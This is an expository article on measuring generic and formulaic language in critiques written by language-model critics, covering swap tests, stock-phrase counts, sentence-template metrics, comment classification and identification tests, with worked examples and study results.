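# Generic and formulaic language in critiques written by language models

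## What makes a critique generic

In research on language models, a critic is a model that evaluates a piece of work and comments on it in writing. Critics grade the answers of other models, comment on student essays, review scientific papers and pick the better of two responses. The critic's verdict is a score, a right-or-wrong label or a choice between two responses, and people usually call the critic a judge when the verdict is what matters. The critique is the written part, which includes praise, flaws found, suggestions and reasons for the verdict. Some papers, such as *CRITIQUELLM* (Ke, Wen and colleagues, 2023), use "critique" for the score or label together with its explanation.

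A comment is generic when it would apply about as well to many other responses to the same task. "Clear, accurate and helpful" and "could go into more depth" are familiar examples. How much such comments matter depends on how the critique is used.

Some critiques are written for people to read. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to point out flaws in summaries. Human labelers who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers who did not. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes AI reviews given to people at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Authors and reviewers broadly found the reviews useful, though the reviews were longer than readers wanted and did not distinguish well between serious and minor problems.

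Other critiques go to a model, which rewrites the work in response. In *CriticGen* (2026), a single model scores an answer, diagnoses its weaknesses, writes a suggestion and then carries it out.

Critics also supply the reward for training other models. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes scalar reward models, which assign a number to a response, from generative reward models, which write a critique comparing two responses and then predict which one people would prefer. For the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and used a generative one for tasks that no simple rule or test case can check.

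A person can skip an empty sentence in a critique, but a model told to revise will probably change something even though the sentence doesn't indicate what to change. In training, the critic's verdict may be the only part of its output that counts. Li and colleagues point out that a critic choosing between two responses can pick the right one even when its critique is unreliable.

### The swap test

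A simple way to find out whether a comment is generic is to attach it to a different response and see whether it still seems to fit. Suppose that someone asks why the Earth has seasons, and a model answers:

> The Earth's axis tilts by about 23 degrees. In June the northern half leans toward the Sun, so it gets longer days and stronger light. In December it leans away. This is also why Australia has its summer in July.

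The last sentence contains a planted error, since July falls in the Australian winter. Three critics comment on the answer. The first offers stock praise: "A clear and accurate answer that explains the topic in simple language." The second complains vaguely: "Good overall, but some of the details could be more precise." The third identifies the error: "The last sentence has the wrong month. July is winter in Australia, and summer there runs from December to February."

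Now attach each comment to another answer to the same question, one with no mistakes in it:

> Seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis, not from its distance to the Sun. The hemisphere tilted toward the Sun has long days and a high midday sun. Half a year later, the other hemisphere does.

The praise transfers without any change of wording. It was false of the July answer and happens to be true of this one, but it reads equally well under both. The complaint about details transfers too. It looks shrewd in hindsight because one detail in the July answer was wrong, but the writer of that answer would not know from it which sentence to check, and it sounds just as reasonable under an answer that needs no correction. The comment about Australia does not transfer, because the new answer mentions neither Australia nor July. That comment is an evidence-grounded reason, meaning one that points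 to something a reader can check in the response.

*Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (Karjus, Leoste and Õun, 2026) applies a similar idea in a five-point scale for chatbot feedback on essays. Feedback that "could fit almost any essay" gets a 1, feedback that reflects the essay's topic but little else gets a 2, and feedback that "would not fit many other essays without major changes" gets a 5. Feedback that matches only the topic is the reason for taking the second response from the same task. "The account of the Earth's tilt is easy to follow" would be out of place under an essay on tax law, but it fits nearly every answer about the seasons.

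The outcome also depends on which errors the other responses contain. If half of a school class believes that Australians have summer in July, the comment about Australia fits half of the class's answers but is still useful. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) has a control condition at the other extreme, which replaces a detailed critique with a fixed text: "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." This text fits every wrong solution to every problem but no correct one, so it conveys only that the solution is wrong.

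A critique can also pass the swap test by merely restating the response. *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Alpaca, a small chat model from that year. Alpaca praised an answer about the diet of frogs for including the important information that some species also eat fruit, vegetables and nectar. This remark would make no sense under an answer that didn't mention nectar, so it passes the test. But apart from the word "important", it only paraphrases the answer, and the writer learns very little from it.

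### Formulaic, false, lenient and short

People who complain of generic feedback often have a different fault in mind, and the remedies differ.

Formulaic wording means phrases or sentence patterns that recur from critique to critique. A formulaic critique can still be specific. Saunders and colleagues trained models to criticise sums of two six-digit numbers, and every critique followed one pattern, stating which digit was wrong and what it should be. For a wrong answer to 505579 + 900050, the critique was that the digit at index 6, counting from the right, should be 4. This tells the reader exactly what to change. A critique can also be generic without being formulaic. "This reads like a patient neighbour explaining something over the fence" is a fresh sentence, but it would suit either answer about the seasons.

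*Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) suggests that feedback can be repetitive in wording yet specific in content. The researchers made three damaged copies of each of 326 short stories, by swapping two sentences, deleting one, or translating the text into German and back ten times. Eight models then wrote feedback under several prompts. The researchers measured how many three-word sequences each piece of feedback shared with the rest, and human annotators judged a sample for specificity. A prompt for a bulleted list, with categories of problem supplied, produced the most repetition (0.56, leaving out replies that simply approved the story), and a prompt to spot the one problem produced the least (0.38). Yet annotators rated the bulleted feedback as more specific, at 0.84 against 0.79. Across models, however, more repetition did go with less specificity. Bloomz 7B's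 feedback was the most repetitive and scored 0.29 for specificity, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's was the least repetitive and scored 0.95. Repetition is therefore a fair warning sign of generic feedback when comparing critics under the same prompt, but a weaker one when the prompt dictates the form.

A specific comment can be false, or true but beside the point. "The axis tilts by 32 degrees, not 23" applies only to the July answer, but it is wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.95 for specificity, but 0.79 on whether its suggestions would improve the story, 0.70 on whether they would fix the biggest problem, and 0.50 on whether they would repair the damage that Rashkin and colleagues had done to it. Careful rubrics therefore score these qualities separately. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), for example, scores a critique on being specific, actionable, important,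 faithful, comprehensive and constructive. Specificity does make a comment easier to check. Anyone can look up the tilt of the Earth, but "some of the details could be more precise" is nearly impossible to refute.

Leniency is also a separate matter, because a harsh comment can be empty, like the instruction to redo the solution, and praise can be specific. The comment "Ruling out distance from the Sun at the start heads off the usual misunderstanding" praises something that only the second answer about the seasons does. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026), a study of AI support for student writers, checks whether praise concerns a real strength and whether it refers to detailed content.

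The length of a critique is not a reliable sign of whether it is generic. Saunders and colleagues print a one-sentence critique, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game", of a summary that had missed this fact. Long feedback can still be bland. In *GoodPoint* (2026), a study of feedback on scientific papers, human reviewers made an average of 5.7 separate points per paper. The small open model Qwen-3-8B made 20.9, but lack of specificity was most noticeable in open models of about that size. After training on authors' responses to reviews, one GoodPoint model made 5.7 points per paper and scored higher for specificity.

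Even specific feedback may not help its reader. Karjus and colleagues collected 2,988 essays by Estonian students, each with chatbot feedback and the student's opinion of it. GPT-5.4 rated 99% of the feedback 4 or 5 on the specificity scale, while the students called 57% of it helpful. More specific feedback drew fewer complaints about being generic or repetitive, but the link between specificity and helpfulness was too weak to distinguish from chance. The 99% figure calls for caution because the course gave every student a prompt that told the chatbot to be concrete and to tie its advice to the essay, and because the researchers report human checks on GPT-5.4's other labels but not on its specificity ratings.

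### When a generic comment does no harm

If a response has nothing wrong with it, "this is correct" may be all there is to say. Wang and colleagues' seven-point scale for rating feedback gives at least a 4 to feedback that correctly confirms a right answer, and higher scores if it also makes useful suggestions.

Stock approval is informative only to the extent that the critic withholds it when approval would be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues told every model to write "The text is perfect as-is" if a story had no problems. Only a quarter of the stories were undamaged, so a model that used the phrase at random would have been right about 25% of the time. GPT-3.5 used it in 43% of its feedback and was right in 29% of those cases, so a writer learned almost nothing from it. Gemini 1.5 Pro used it in 7% of its feedback and was right in 52% of those cases, which is still not good but makes the same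 sentence much more informative.

A critic that must always name a specific flaw will give worse critiques when less is wrong. Saunders and colleagues' model had to produce a critique when asked, even of a perfect answer, and they used the model's separate estimate of whether the answer had any flaw to decide whether to ask. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, annotators gave suggestions for undamaged stories a correctness score of 0.63, compared with 0.77 for stories damaged by repeated translation.

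Comparisons have a similar exception. If two responses differ only by a comma, "both are clear and complete" is a legitimate reason to call a tie. Attaching one response's critique to the other doesn't show whether the critique is generic, because any accurate comment on one will fit the other. This exception applies to responses that are nearly identical, not to those that are only similar in quality. Two answers can be equally good for quite different reasons, and calling both "well written" does not compare those reasons.

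### Early observations

Human reviewers write generic comments too. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports an experiment at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in which a language model commented on more than 20,000 reviews, checking for faults such as vague or generic criticism. Complaints that models write generic critiques go back at least to 2023, when people began using small open models as critics.

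In *Shepherd* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained a critic with 7 billion parameters and compared it with ChatGPT and two models of its own size: Alpaca, and SelFee, which was trained to comment on and revise its own answers. Alpaca tended to praise everything. When a test answer recommended the stock market, mutual funds, bonds and real estate as investments "with no risk at all", Alpaca called it well structured and comprehensive. SelFee's usual fault was vagueness, and it often asked for more examples when the answer already had plenty. Human raters gave Alpaca an average of 2.9 out of 7 and SelFee 3.8. GPT-4 rated the same feedback 4.7 and 5.5, and Wang and colleagues noticed that it favored SelFee's general suggestions, while human raters mostly did not. The scores don't show how common vagueness was, because a 3 covers both vague feedback and feedback that ignores the response and answers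 the question instead.

Ke and colleagues argued in *CRITIQUELLM* that critics trained on evaluations written by GPT-4 produce uninformative critiques that do not show how one text differs from another, especially when the critic has no reference answer to compare against. In their main results, the correlation between ChatGPT's scores and human scores for individual texts fell from 0.44 to 0.29 without a reference, and GPT-4's fell from 0.63 to 0.52. These drops are consistent with vaguer comments, but the correlations measure only the scores.

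A year later, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICEVAL*, had human annotators sort the failures in critiques from a wide range of models. Their list has eleven named failure modes and a category for the rest, and "generic" is not among them. The nearest entries are missing or poor suggestions, repetitive or irrelevant text and, for comparisons of two responses, a lack of effective comparative analysis, which was the most frequent failure in comparisons. In feedback on single responses, the most frequent failures were missed errors and missing or weak suggestions. A critique that gave a flawed answer only stock praise would be classed as missing the errors. That category is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a critic that examined the answer and overlooked something from one that would have written the same critique of any answer.

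## Counting stock phrases and classifying comments

The swap test determines whether a single comment is generic. Judging how generic a critic is requires many of its critiques and a repeatable procedure. An evaluator collects the critic's comments on work of known and varied quality, counts the phrases and sentence patterns that recur, corrects the counts for length, and compares them with the same counts for human critics. The evaluator then sorts the comments by content, because repeated wording can carry exact information, as it did in the critiques of six-digit sums.

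### Choosing critiques to compare

The work being critiqued has to vary in quality, since stock approval is not a fault in a critique of excellent work. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, drew 50 papers at random from the submissions to ICLR 2026, of which the conference had rejected 29. They saved the manuscripts before revision so that models and human reviewers judged the same text. Three models reviewed each paper: OpenAI's GPT-5 and two models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking. The researchers compared these reviews with 192 reviews of the same papers by the conference's own reviewers. They repeated the exercise with 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, all accepted, since the journal does not publish its rejections.

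The prompts instructed the models to avoid boilerplate, keep only their least generic points, and cite sections, figures or tables as evidence. Any stock language in the results therefore appeared despite an explicit ban. All three models date from 2025, and later models may behave differently.

Acceptance is a rough guide to quality. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) instead planted known flaws in 257 papers from AI conferences. They had a language model map each paper's claims and evidence as a graph, then inserted one contradiction at a time, which gave 1,164 flawed versions. A contradiction of a main claim counted as severe, and one many steps away from any main claim as minor. Planting a flaw makes it possible to tell whether a vague review missed a problem or had little to find. Given four reviews per paper, their own review system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, found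 more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next best system. It did much worse on real errors. For papers withdrawn by their authors, its reviews identified the stated problem in 16% of cases under strict matching and 26% under looser matching.

The human reviews in the comparison need checking too, since people do not write all the reviews they submit. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used labels from a detector that classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as AI-generated. If the same share held among Fichtl and colleagues' 192 "human" reviews, a model wrote about 40 of them. Even limited use of models can change reviews. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) describes a randomized trial at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, in which allowing reviewers limited use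 of language models made reviews 5.5–7% longer. Reviews from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 make a cleaner baseline, if the task allows it.

### Counting phrases

Fichtl and colleagues searched the reviews for six expressions of approval: "highly recommend", "suitable for publication", "make a significant impact", "valuable contribution", "significant contribution" and "well-written". At least one appeared in 94% of Llama's ICLR reviews (47 of 50), 42% of Qwen's (21 of 50), 32% of GPT-5's (16 of 50) and 23% of the human reviews (44 of 192). The conference accepted only 21 of the 50 papers, so Llama must have used these phrases in its reviews of at least 26 of the 29 rejected papers. In 5 of its 31 reviews for *Nature Communications*, Llama's text broke down into a string of short compliments, and one review ended with 64 in a row.

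The researchers also searched the weaknesses and suggestions for remarks that would suit almost any machine-learning paper, such as a request for "comparison with more recent work" or a worry about "computational cost". Llama used each phrase on between 9 and 37 of the 50 papers, Qwen on between 2 and 24, and GPT-5 on between 0 and 8. No phrase appeared in more than 14 of the 192 human reviews. In a typical case, Llama asked for a more comprehensive analysis of hyperparameter sensitivity, or how much the results depend on settings chosen before training.

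Searching for a prepared list of phrases finds only those that somebody thought of, and it does not distinguish "a significant contribution" from "not a significant contribution". Baumann and colleagues instead looked for any string of words that a critic reused across papers. They had GPT-5.1 and Claude review 60 papers from ICLR 2026. GPT-5.1 used its most common phrase, "if not, can you comment on", for 13.3% of the papers, and Claude used its most common phrase, "how does the method handle", for 21.7%. In the real ICLR reviews, the most common phrases appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. These openings are formulaic, but a question that begins "how does the method handle" may end with a detail specific to one paper.

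Part of the gap comes from comparing one writer with thousands. A person with 60 papers to review would presumably have favorite questions too. Another measurement by Baumann and colleagues supports this reading. They converted each review into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meaning and wording, and computed the average similarity between reviews of different papers. The average was 0.470 for human reviewers, 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1. But for the AI-generated reviews that people had submitted to ICLR, which came from many users and probably from several models, the average was only 0.486, against 0.467 for all other reviews. The fairest human baseline for a single model would be a set of reviews by the same person.

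### Correcting for length

A longer review is more likely to contain any given phrase. On ICLR papers, GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words, Qwen's 2,579, Llama's 1,893 and the human reviews 454. Fichtl and colleagues report the phrase counts without adjusting for length, so the following correction is a new calculation from their figures.

Assume that stock phrases turn up at a constant rate of *r* per 1,000 words, independently of one another, and that every review by a given critic has that critic's average length of *L* thousand words. The chance that a review contains none of the phrases is then e^(−*rL*), and the share of reviews with at least one is *p* = 1 − e^(−*rL*). Solving for the rate gives

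*r* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *L*.

For Llama on ICLR, *p* is 0.94 and *L* is 1.893, so *r* is 2.81 divided by 1.893, or about 1.5 phrases per 1,000 words. The table gives the results for both venues.

| Critic | ICLR: reviews with a phrase | Average words | Estimated phrases per 1,000 words | *Nature Communications*: reviews with a phrase | Average words | Estimated phrases per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
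| Llama 4 Scout | 47 of 50 | 1,893 | 1.5 | 30 of 31 | 992 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 21 of 50 | 2,579 | 0.2 | 22 of 31 | 913 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 16 of 50 | 3,447 | 0.1 | 3 of 31 | 1,306 | 0.1 |
| Human reviewers | 44 of 192 | 454 | 0.6 | 20 of 96 | 550 | 0.4 |

On ICLR, two of the models, GPT-5 and Qwen, used stock approval in a larger share of reviews than people did, but less often per word.

This assumption is doubtful, however. Reviews tend to express approval once, near the end, regardless of their length. For phrases of approval, the raw share is therefore the better comparison, because correcting for length makes critics that write long reviews look less formulaic than they are. Llama's strings of compliments also violate the assumption, because one stock phrase made the next more likely. The figure of 3.5 is also fragile, since it depends on the single Llama review that had none of the phrases.

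The results that are safest to trust hold whether one counts per review or per word. Llama used more stock approval than human reviewers at both ICLR and *Nature Communications*. At *Nature Communications*, Qwen also used more than human reviewers, and GPT-5 used less. Whether GPT-5 and Qwen used more or less than human reviewers on ICLR depends on the counting method.

Length distorts measures of vocabulary as well, because any text repeats more of its words as it goes on. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares human reviews with those of 12 models by type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Human reviews scored 0.73 and the models 0.57 to 0.70. A lower ratio can be a sign of more formulaic writing, but the models' reviews were also longer, averaging 194 to 516 words against 155 for the human reviews. Cutting all the texts to the same length before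 measuring removes the effect of length. Length can't fully explain the scores, though, because the model with the shortest reviews, Llama-3.3-70B, also had the lowest ratio.

### Finding repeated sentence patterns

"The answer is clear and accurate" and "The response is thorough and helpful" have the same grammatical structure, but a search for longer phrases misses the similarity because they share only the words "the", "is" and "and". *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar et al., 2024) presents a way to count such patterns. Software labels every word with its part of speech, which turns both sentences into determiner, noun, verb, adjective, conjunction, adjective. It then looks for sequences of four to eight labels that recur across the collection. A frequent sequence is called a template, and in practice the researchers keep the 100 most common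 ones.

The simplest measure is the share of texts that contain at least one template. Because long texts are more likely to contain one, Shaib and colleagues also compute templates per token, the average number of templates in a text divided by the average number of words. If one critic averages 4 templates in 100 words and another averages 12 in 600, the second uses more templates per critique but half as many per word (0.02 against 0.04).

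Their other measure uses the file compression program gzip, which replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. The researchers join all the part-of-speech labels into one sequence, compress it, and divide the original size by the compressed size. If 60,000 characters shrink to 10,000, the ratio is 6, and a higher ratio means more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which presents the software for these measures, inverts the ratio, dividing compressed size by original size, so anyone comparing published figures should check which definition was used. Larger files also compress better, so the collections should be of similar size.

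Shaib and colleagues did not study critiques, but they had OLMo-7B, a small open model, write something similar: summaries of collections of film reviews. Between 96% and 98% of the summaries contained a template of six labels, and making the model's word choice more random hardly changed this. Models also used templates more than the human reference texts did. Evaluators of creative writing have since adopted both measures, for instance in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026). When applied to critiques, the two measures capture only formulaic wording.

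### Measuring granularity and references

A critique can avoid every listed phrase and still be vague. Fichtl and colleagues therefore also measured how specifically the reviews named things, using a score that Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues introduced in *Granuscore* (2026). Lower scores mean more specific wording. For example, "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29.32, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 81.60.

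To compute Granuscore, software picks out the noun phrases in a text. An embedding model trained on a hierarchy of concepts then places each phrase inside a ball, with general concepts near the center and narrow ones toward the edge. A set of decision trees estimates the phrase's granularity from its distance to the center and from its distances and similarities to 999 fixed reference entities. The software converts this estimate into a percentile among about 119,000 nouns. A sentence's score is the average of its phrases' scores, and a longer text's score is the average of its sentences' scores after the software drops the coarsest fifth. In tests on short answers with a known order from fine to coarse, Granuscore ordered 84% of pairs correctly, and 89% when both answers came from the same hierarchy, such as San Diego and California.

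On the ICLR reviews, GPT-5 averaged 60.7, human reviewers 68.4, Qwen 70.0 and Llama 70.1. Human reviews had a standard deviation of 4.7, so Qwen and Llama were only a little coarser than a typical human reviewer, while GPT-5 was clearly finer. The order was the same at *Nature Communications*, where GPT-5 averaged 61.5, human reviewers 65.5, Qwen 67.9 and Llama 73.0.

These differences are informative, but granularity is not the same as specificity. Ellinger and colleagues note that "The skateboarder won the competition" becomes more specific when "and set a new record" is added, although none of its terms becomes more fine-grained. The opposite case matters more for critiques. A comment that merely repeats a paper's technical terms and then praises them may get a fine-grained score, but the paper's author learns as little from it as from Alpaca's remark about frogs and nectar.

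References to parts of the work are easier to interpret. Fichtl and colleagues counted the words "Figure", "Table", "Section" and "Equation" followed by a number. GPT-5 made about 113 such references per ICLR review, Qwen 28, human reviewers 1.3 and Llama 0.4. Review length explains only part of the difference, since the rates per 1,000 words are roughly 33, 11, 3 and 0.2, in the same order. However, the prompt asked the models for such references, and a literal search misses abbreviations like "Fig. 3", which people often use. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark that compares human and model reviews, reports a somewhat higher human average of 2.26 references per review.

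### Sorting comments by content

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons that critics give for preferring one response to another. Evidence-grounded reasons include those that give the exact location of an error. Criterion-grounded reasons invoke a standard without locating the problem, as in "the code has a logical error". Generic or style reasons are broad justifications like "Response B is more detailed".

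Of the two answers about the seasons, A is the one with the July mistake and B is the correct one. "A puts the Australian summer in July, which is a winter month there" is evidence-grounded. "A contains a factual error" is criterion-grounded, and "B is better written" belongs in the generic or style class. The criterion-grounded reason is also generic by the swap test, since it fits any answer with a mistake. It has its own class because it at least makes a claim that could be false.

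Wang and colleagues also defined seven flaws that a reason can have. The examples below are invented and compare the same two answers.

| Flaw | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F1, style only | Concerns format, length or tone, not content | "B is shorter and reads more smoothly." |
| F2, generic correctness | Calls one response more correct without evidence | "B is more accurate." |
| F3, generic relevance | Calls one response more relevant without pointing to content | "B stays closer to the question." |
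| F4, single-sided praise | Praises one response without comparing it to the other | "B rules out distance from the Sun as the cause." |
| F5, unfalsifiable | Nobody could confirm or refute it from the responses | "B will stay with readers for longer." |
| F6, non sequitur | The conclusion does not follow from the premises | "A gives the tilt in degrees, so B is the more careful answer." |
| F7, contradiction | Conflicts with another statement in the same critique | "Neither answer has any errors", after a complaint about July |

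A comment can be specific and still be flawed as a reason for preferring one response. The example of single-sided praise is specific because it points to a particular line in B and would be false of A. Its only flaw, as a reason for preferring B, is that it leaves out what A does. Real lists of reasons mix the kinds. When Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compared two pieces of fan fiction, it wrote both "Response B has a better plot" and "Response B includes Kakashi". The first would suit any pair of stories. Anyone can check the second, but it doesn't explain why the presence of Kakashi, a character in the series, makes the story better. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, assign the flaws, and they used the classes and flaws to track how a critic's reasons change during training.

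Feedback on a single piece of work needs a different scheme. Learning Commons' *Student Response Specificity evaluator*, last updated in June 2026, has a language model check four things:

- whether the feedback refers to the student's own idea, wording or use of evidence
- whether it is a stock phrase that could apply to any response
- whether it rests on an accurate reading of the response
- whether it addresses something that the student did not say or attempt

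The accuracy checks catch comments that look specific but are wrong. Learning Commons validated the evaluator with one model at one setting and warns that other configurations may be less accurate. Karjus and colleagues sensibly instructed the model, in the prompt for their own five-point scale, not to score by length alone.

The unit of classification should be the single comment. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) records whether certain elements appeared anywhere in a piece of feedback, in 35 pieces from each of seven models. Every piece contained praise, so recording its presence could not distinguish the models. Comments on errors appeared in 0 to 5 of each model's 35 pieces. These low counts are hard to judge without knowing how many errors the students had made.

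Sorting comments by content can also show people to be less specific than automated reviewers, contrary to expectation. Teo and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to label each strength and weakness in a set of reviews as concerning either a part of the paper, such as the method or the experiments, or the paper as a whole. Human reviewers devoted a larger share of their praise to the paper as a whole than two automated systems did. One system was Teo and colleagues' own, and the other was AgentReview, which simulates a review committee with several language models. People tended to praise clear communication, while the systems tended to praise the experiments and their validity.

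The result does not hold for every critic. Models given a plain review prompt generally distributed their praise more as people did, and GPT-5 mini's criticisms concerned the whole paper about as often as human reviewers' did. A comment on a whole paper can also be specific, if it names a fault that runs through that paper and few others. Specific comments also did not always convince authors. In 38 sessions, researchers tried Teo and colleagues' system on their own manuscripts. They rated every part of its reviews as specific, at least one point above neutral on a five-point scale, but agreed with only 68% of the weaknesses on which they gave an opinion.

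A comment can include an argument and a recommendation and still be generic, so these features can mislead a classifier. Llama's complaint about hyperparameter sensitivity has both, but it would apply to most machine-learning papers. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, sorted the weaknesses in reviews of ICLR 2025 papers by their target and by whether the reviewer argued for them or only asserted them. The model-written reviews had more explicit argument, while human reviewers more often identified higher-order weaknesses, such as problems with a paper's framing or contribution. Fichtl and colleagues found that between 97% and 100% of the weaknesses in the models' reviews came with a recommended action, compared with 69% in human reviews.

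Language models do most of this sorting, and they may wrongly reject human comments. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), model judges accepted only 88% of human-written comments on student essays as accurate and helpful. The researchers read all 448 comments that the judges had rejected on these grounds. Some rejections were justified, such as that of "same comment as earlier". But the judges had also rejected short corrections like "comma after to", personal praise, vague remarks grounded in the student's writing, and comments on contradictions that were visible in the full essay but not in the selected excerpt.

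Mistakes also happen in the other direction. When Fichtl and colleagues used a model to match comments about the same point, it matched a single broad compliment from Llama to six separate strengths that human reviewers had named, so the researchers left praise out of their main comparison. A classifier should therefore see the whole response, and people should label a sample of both human and model comments by hand to estimate its error rate for each group.

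## Testing whether a critique fits only its own response

The swap test as described so far needs a reader who can imagine other responses. The five-point scale of Karjus and colleagues has the same weakness, because the model that applies it sees only one essay and its feedback. An identification test supplies real alternatives by giving a judge one response and *n* critiques, one written for that response and the others for different responses to the same task. The judge ranks the critiques from best fit to worst.

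Two numbers summarise the rankings. Top-1 accuracy is the share of responses for which the judge ranks the right critique first. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the right critique, so it is 1/2 for second place and 1/3 for third. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these values over all responses. If the right critique comes first, second and first for three responses, the accuracy is 67% and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1)/3, or 0.83.

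If every critique reads "A clear and accurate answer", the judge can only guess. With *n* candidates, guessing gives an expected accuracy of 1/*n* and an expected mean reciprocal rank of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*)/*n*. That is 20% and 0.457 for five candidates, and 50% and 0.75 for two, so a mean reciprocal rank of 0.75 may be no better than chance. Results are comparable only when the number of candidates is the same.

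*Reviewer2* (Gao, Brantley and Joachims, 2024) used an earlier score of this kind that didn't need a judge. It measured how closely a generated review of a paper resembled human reviews of that paper, then subtracted its average resemblance to human reviews of other papers. A generic review scores low because it resembles both almost equally. But the other papers are mostly on other topics, so a review can score well just by naming its paper's topic. That wouldn't help a critique if the responses were all answers to the same exam question, because they would share a topic.

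### Feedback on 442 exam answers

In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Schaus and Ronval (2026) ran the identification test on feedback from an automatic grader. They used the June 2026 entrance examination in mathematics for engineering students at UCLouvain in Belgium, which had 1,752 handwritten copies in four subjects.

For each question, the grading pipeline crops the scanned page to the printed question and the student's work. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash receives this image, a list of criteria with fixed point values, and instructions to explain errors rather than repeat the criteria. In a single call, it returns a justification for the examiner, a paragraph of feedback for the student, and a true-or-false decision on each criterion. Ordinary software adds up the points. Across the four subjects, the scores correlated with human graders'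 scores at 0.92 to 0.97.

The published example uses an invented answer to protect the students' privacy. The task, worth eight points, is to solve sin²(4*x*) + cos⁴(2*x*) = 1. The answer goes from cos²(2*x*) = 1/3 to cos(2*x*) = √3/3 and omits the negative root. Gemini withheld the two points for that step, named the missing root in its feedback, and advised the student to watch for the ± sign in equations of this form.

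For the identification test, Schaus and Ronval used the feedback on one trigonometry question for all 442 students who sat that paper. The judge, again Gemini 3.8 Flash, received an image of one student's answer, the feedback on that answer, and one to four distractors drawn at random from the other 441 students' feedback, all in shuffled order. The table gives the results for the smallest and largest sets, with 95% confidence intervals.

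| Candidates | Top-1 accuracy | Chance | Mean reciprocal rank | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.9% (94.1–97.7) | 50% | 0.980 (0.971–0.989) | 0.750 |
| 5 | 89.6% (86.7–92.3) | 20% | 0.944 (0.928–0.959) | 0.457 |

With five candidates, the judge was wrong about 46 answers, but it ranked the right feedback second for 38 of them. Most of these errors involved nearly complete solutions that were almost identical. Similar feedback is appropriate for such solutions, so these errors are weak evidence of a flaw in the critic.

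Using one model as both critic and judge is less of a problem than it seems. Models tend to prefer their own prose, but Gemini wrote every candidate here, so the judge could not use style to pick the right one. A greater worry is that the critic and judge may make the same mistakes. If Gemini misreads a handwritten 7 as a 1 while grading, it may misread it again while judging, and the false feedback will seem to fit. Using a different model or a person as the judge would reduce this risk. The result also comes from only one question, in a subject where errors are unusually easy to locate.

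### What the accuracy implies about information

Picking out one of five equally likely candidates takes log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much of this can still be missing once the judge has chosen:

*H*(*X* | *Y*) ≤ *h*(*e*) + *e* log₂(*n* − 1)

Here *X* is the candidate that belongs to the response, *Y* is the judge's first choice, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty about *X* once *Y* is known. The judge's error rate is *e*. The term *h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) is the uncertainty about whether the judge is right. The last term covers cases where the judge is wrong and the right critique could be any of the other *n* − 1.

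With 46 errors in 442 trials, *e* is 0.104. Then *h*(*e*) is 0.48 and the last term is 0.104 × 2, or 0.21, so at most 0.69 bits are missing. The judge's choice therefore carries at least 2.32 − 0.69 = 1.63 bits, about 70% of the information needed for identification. Schaus and Ronval do not report this bound, but it follows from their error count. The bound ranges from about 1.5 to 1.8 bits across their confidence interval for accuracy. It is zero for a judge who guesses, whose error rate is 0.8.

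The full rankings carry slightly more information, because the right feedback was so often second when it was not first. The missing information cannot exceed the uncertainty about the right feedback's position, which is at most 0.58 bits, so the lower bound rises to 1.74 bits. Neither figure shows that the feedback is unique in the class, because singling out one student among 442 would take 8.8 bits and a test with five candidates can provide at most 2.32.

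The test can also be posed as a yes-or-no question. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, showed a model two texts and asked whether they came from the same source or from a shuffled pair. Their score is the share of real pairs the model identifies correctly, plus the same share for shuffled pairs, minus one. A model that gets 90% of the real pairs and 80% of the shuffled ones right scores 0.7, and one that guesses scores 0. The score estimates a lower bound on a form of mutual information, a measure of how much one text reveals about the other. The texts were responses to a common source, such as two summaries of the same document. Pairing a response with its critique would be a new use of the method.

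### Restatements and false comments

A critique that only restates the response, like Alpaca's remark about frogs and nectar, passes both the swap test and the identification test. Robertson and Koyejo similarly warn about texts that share unhelpful content.

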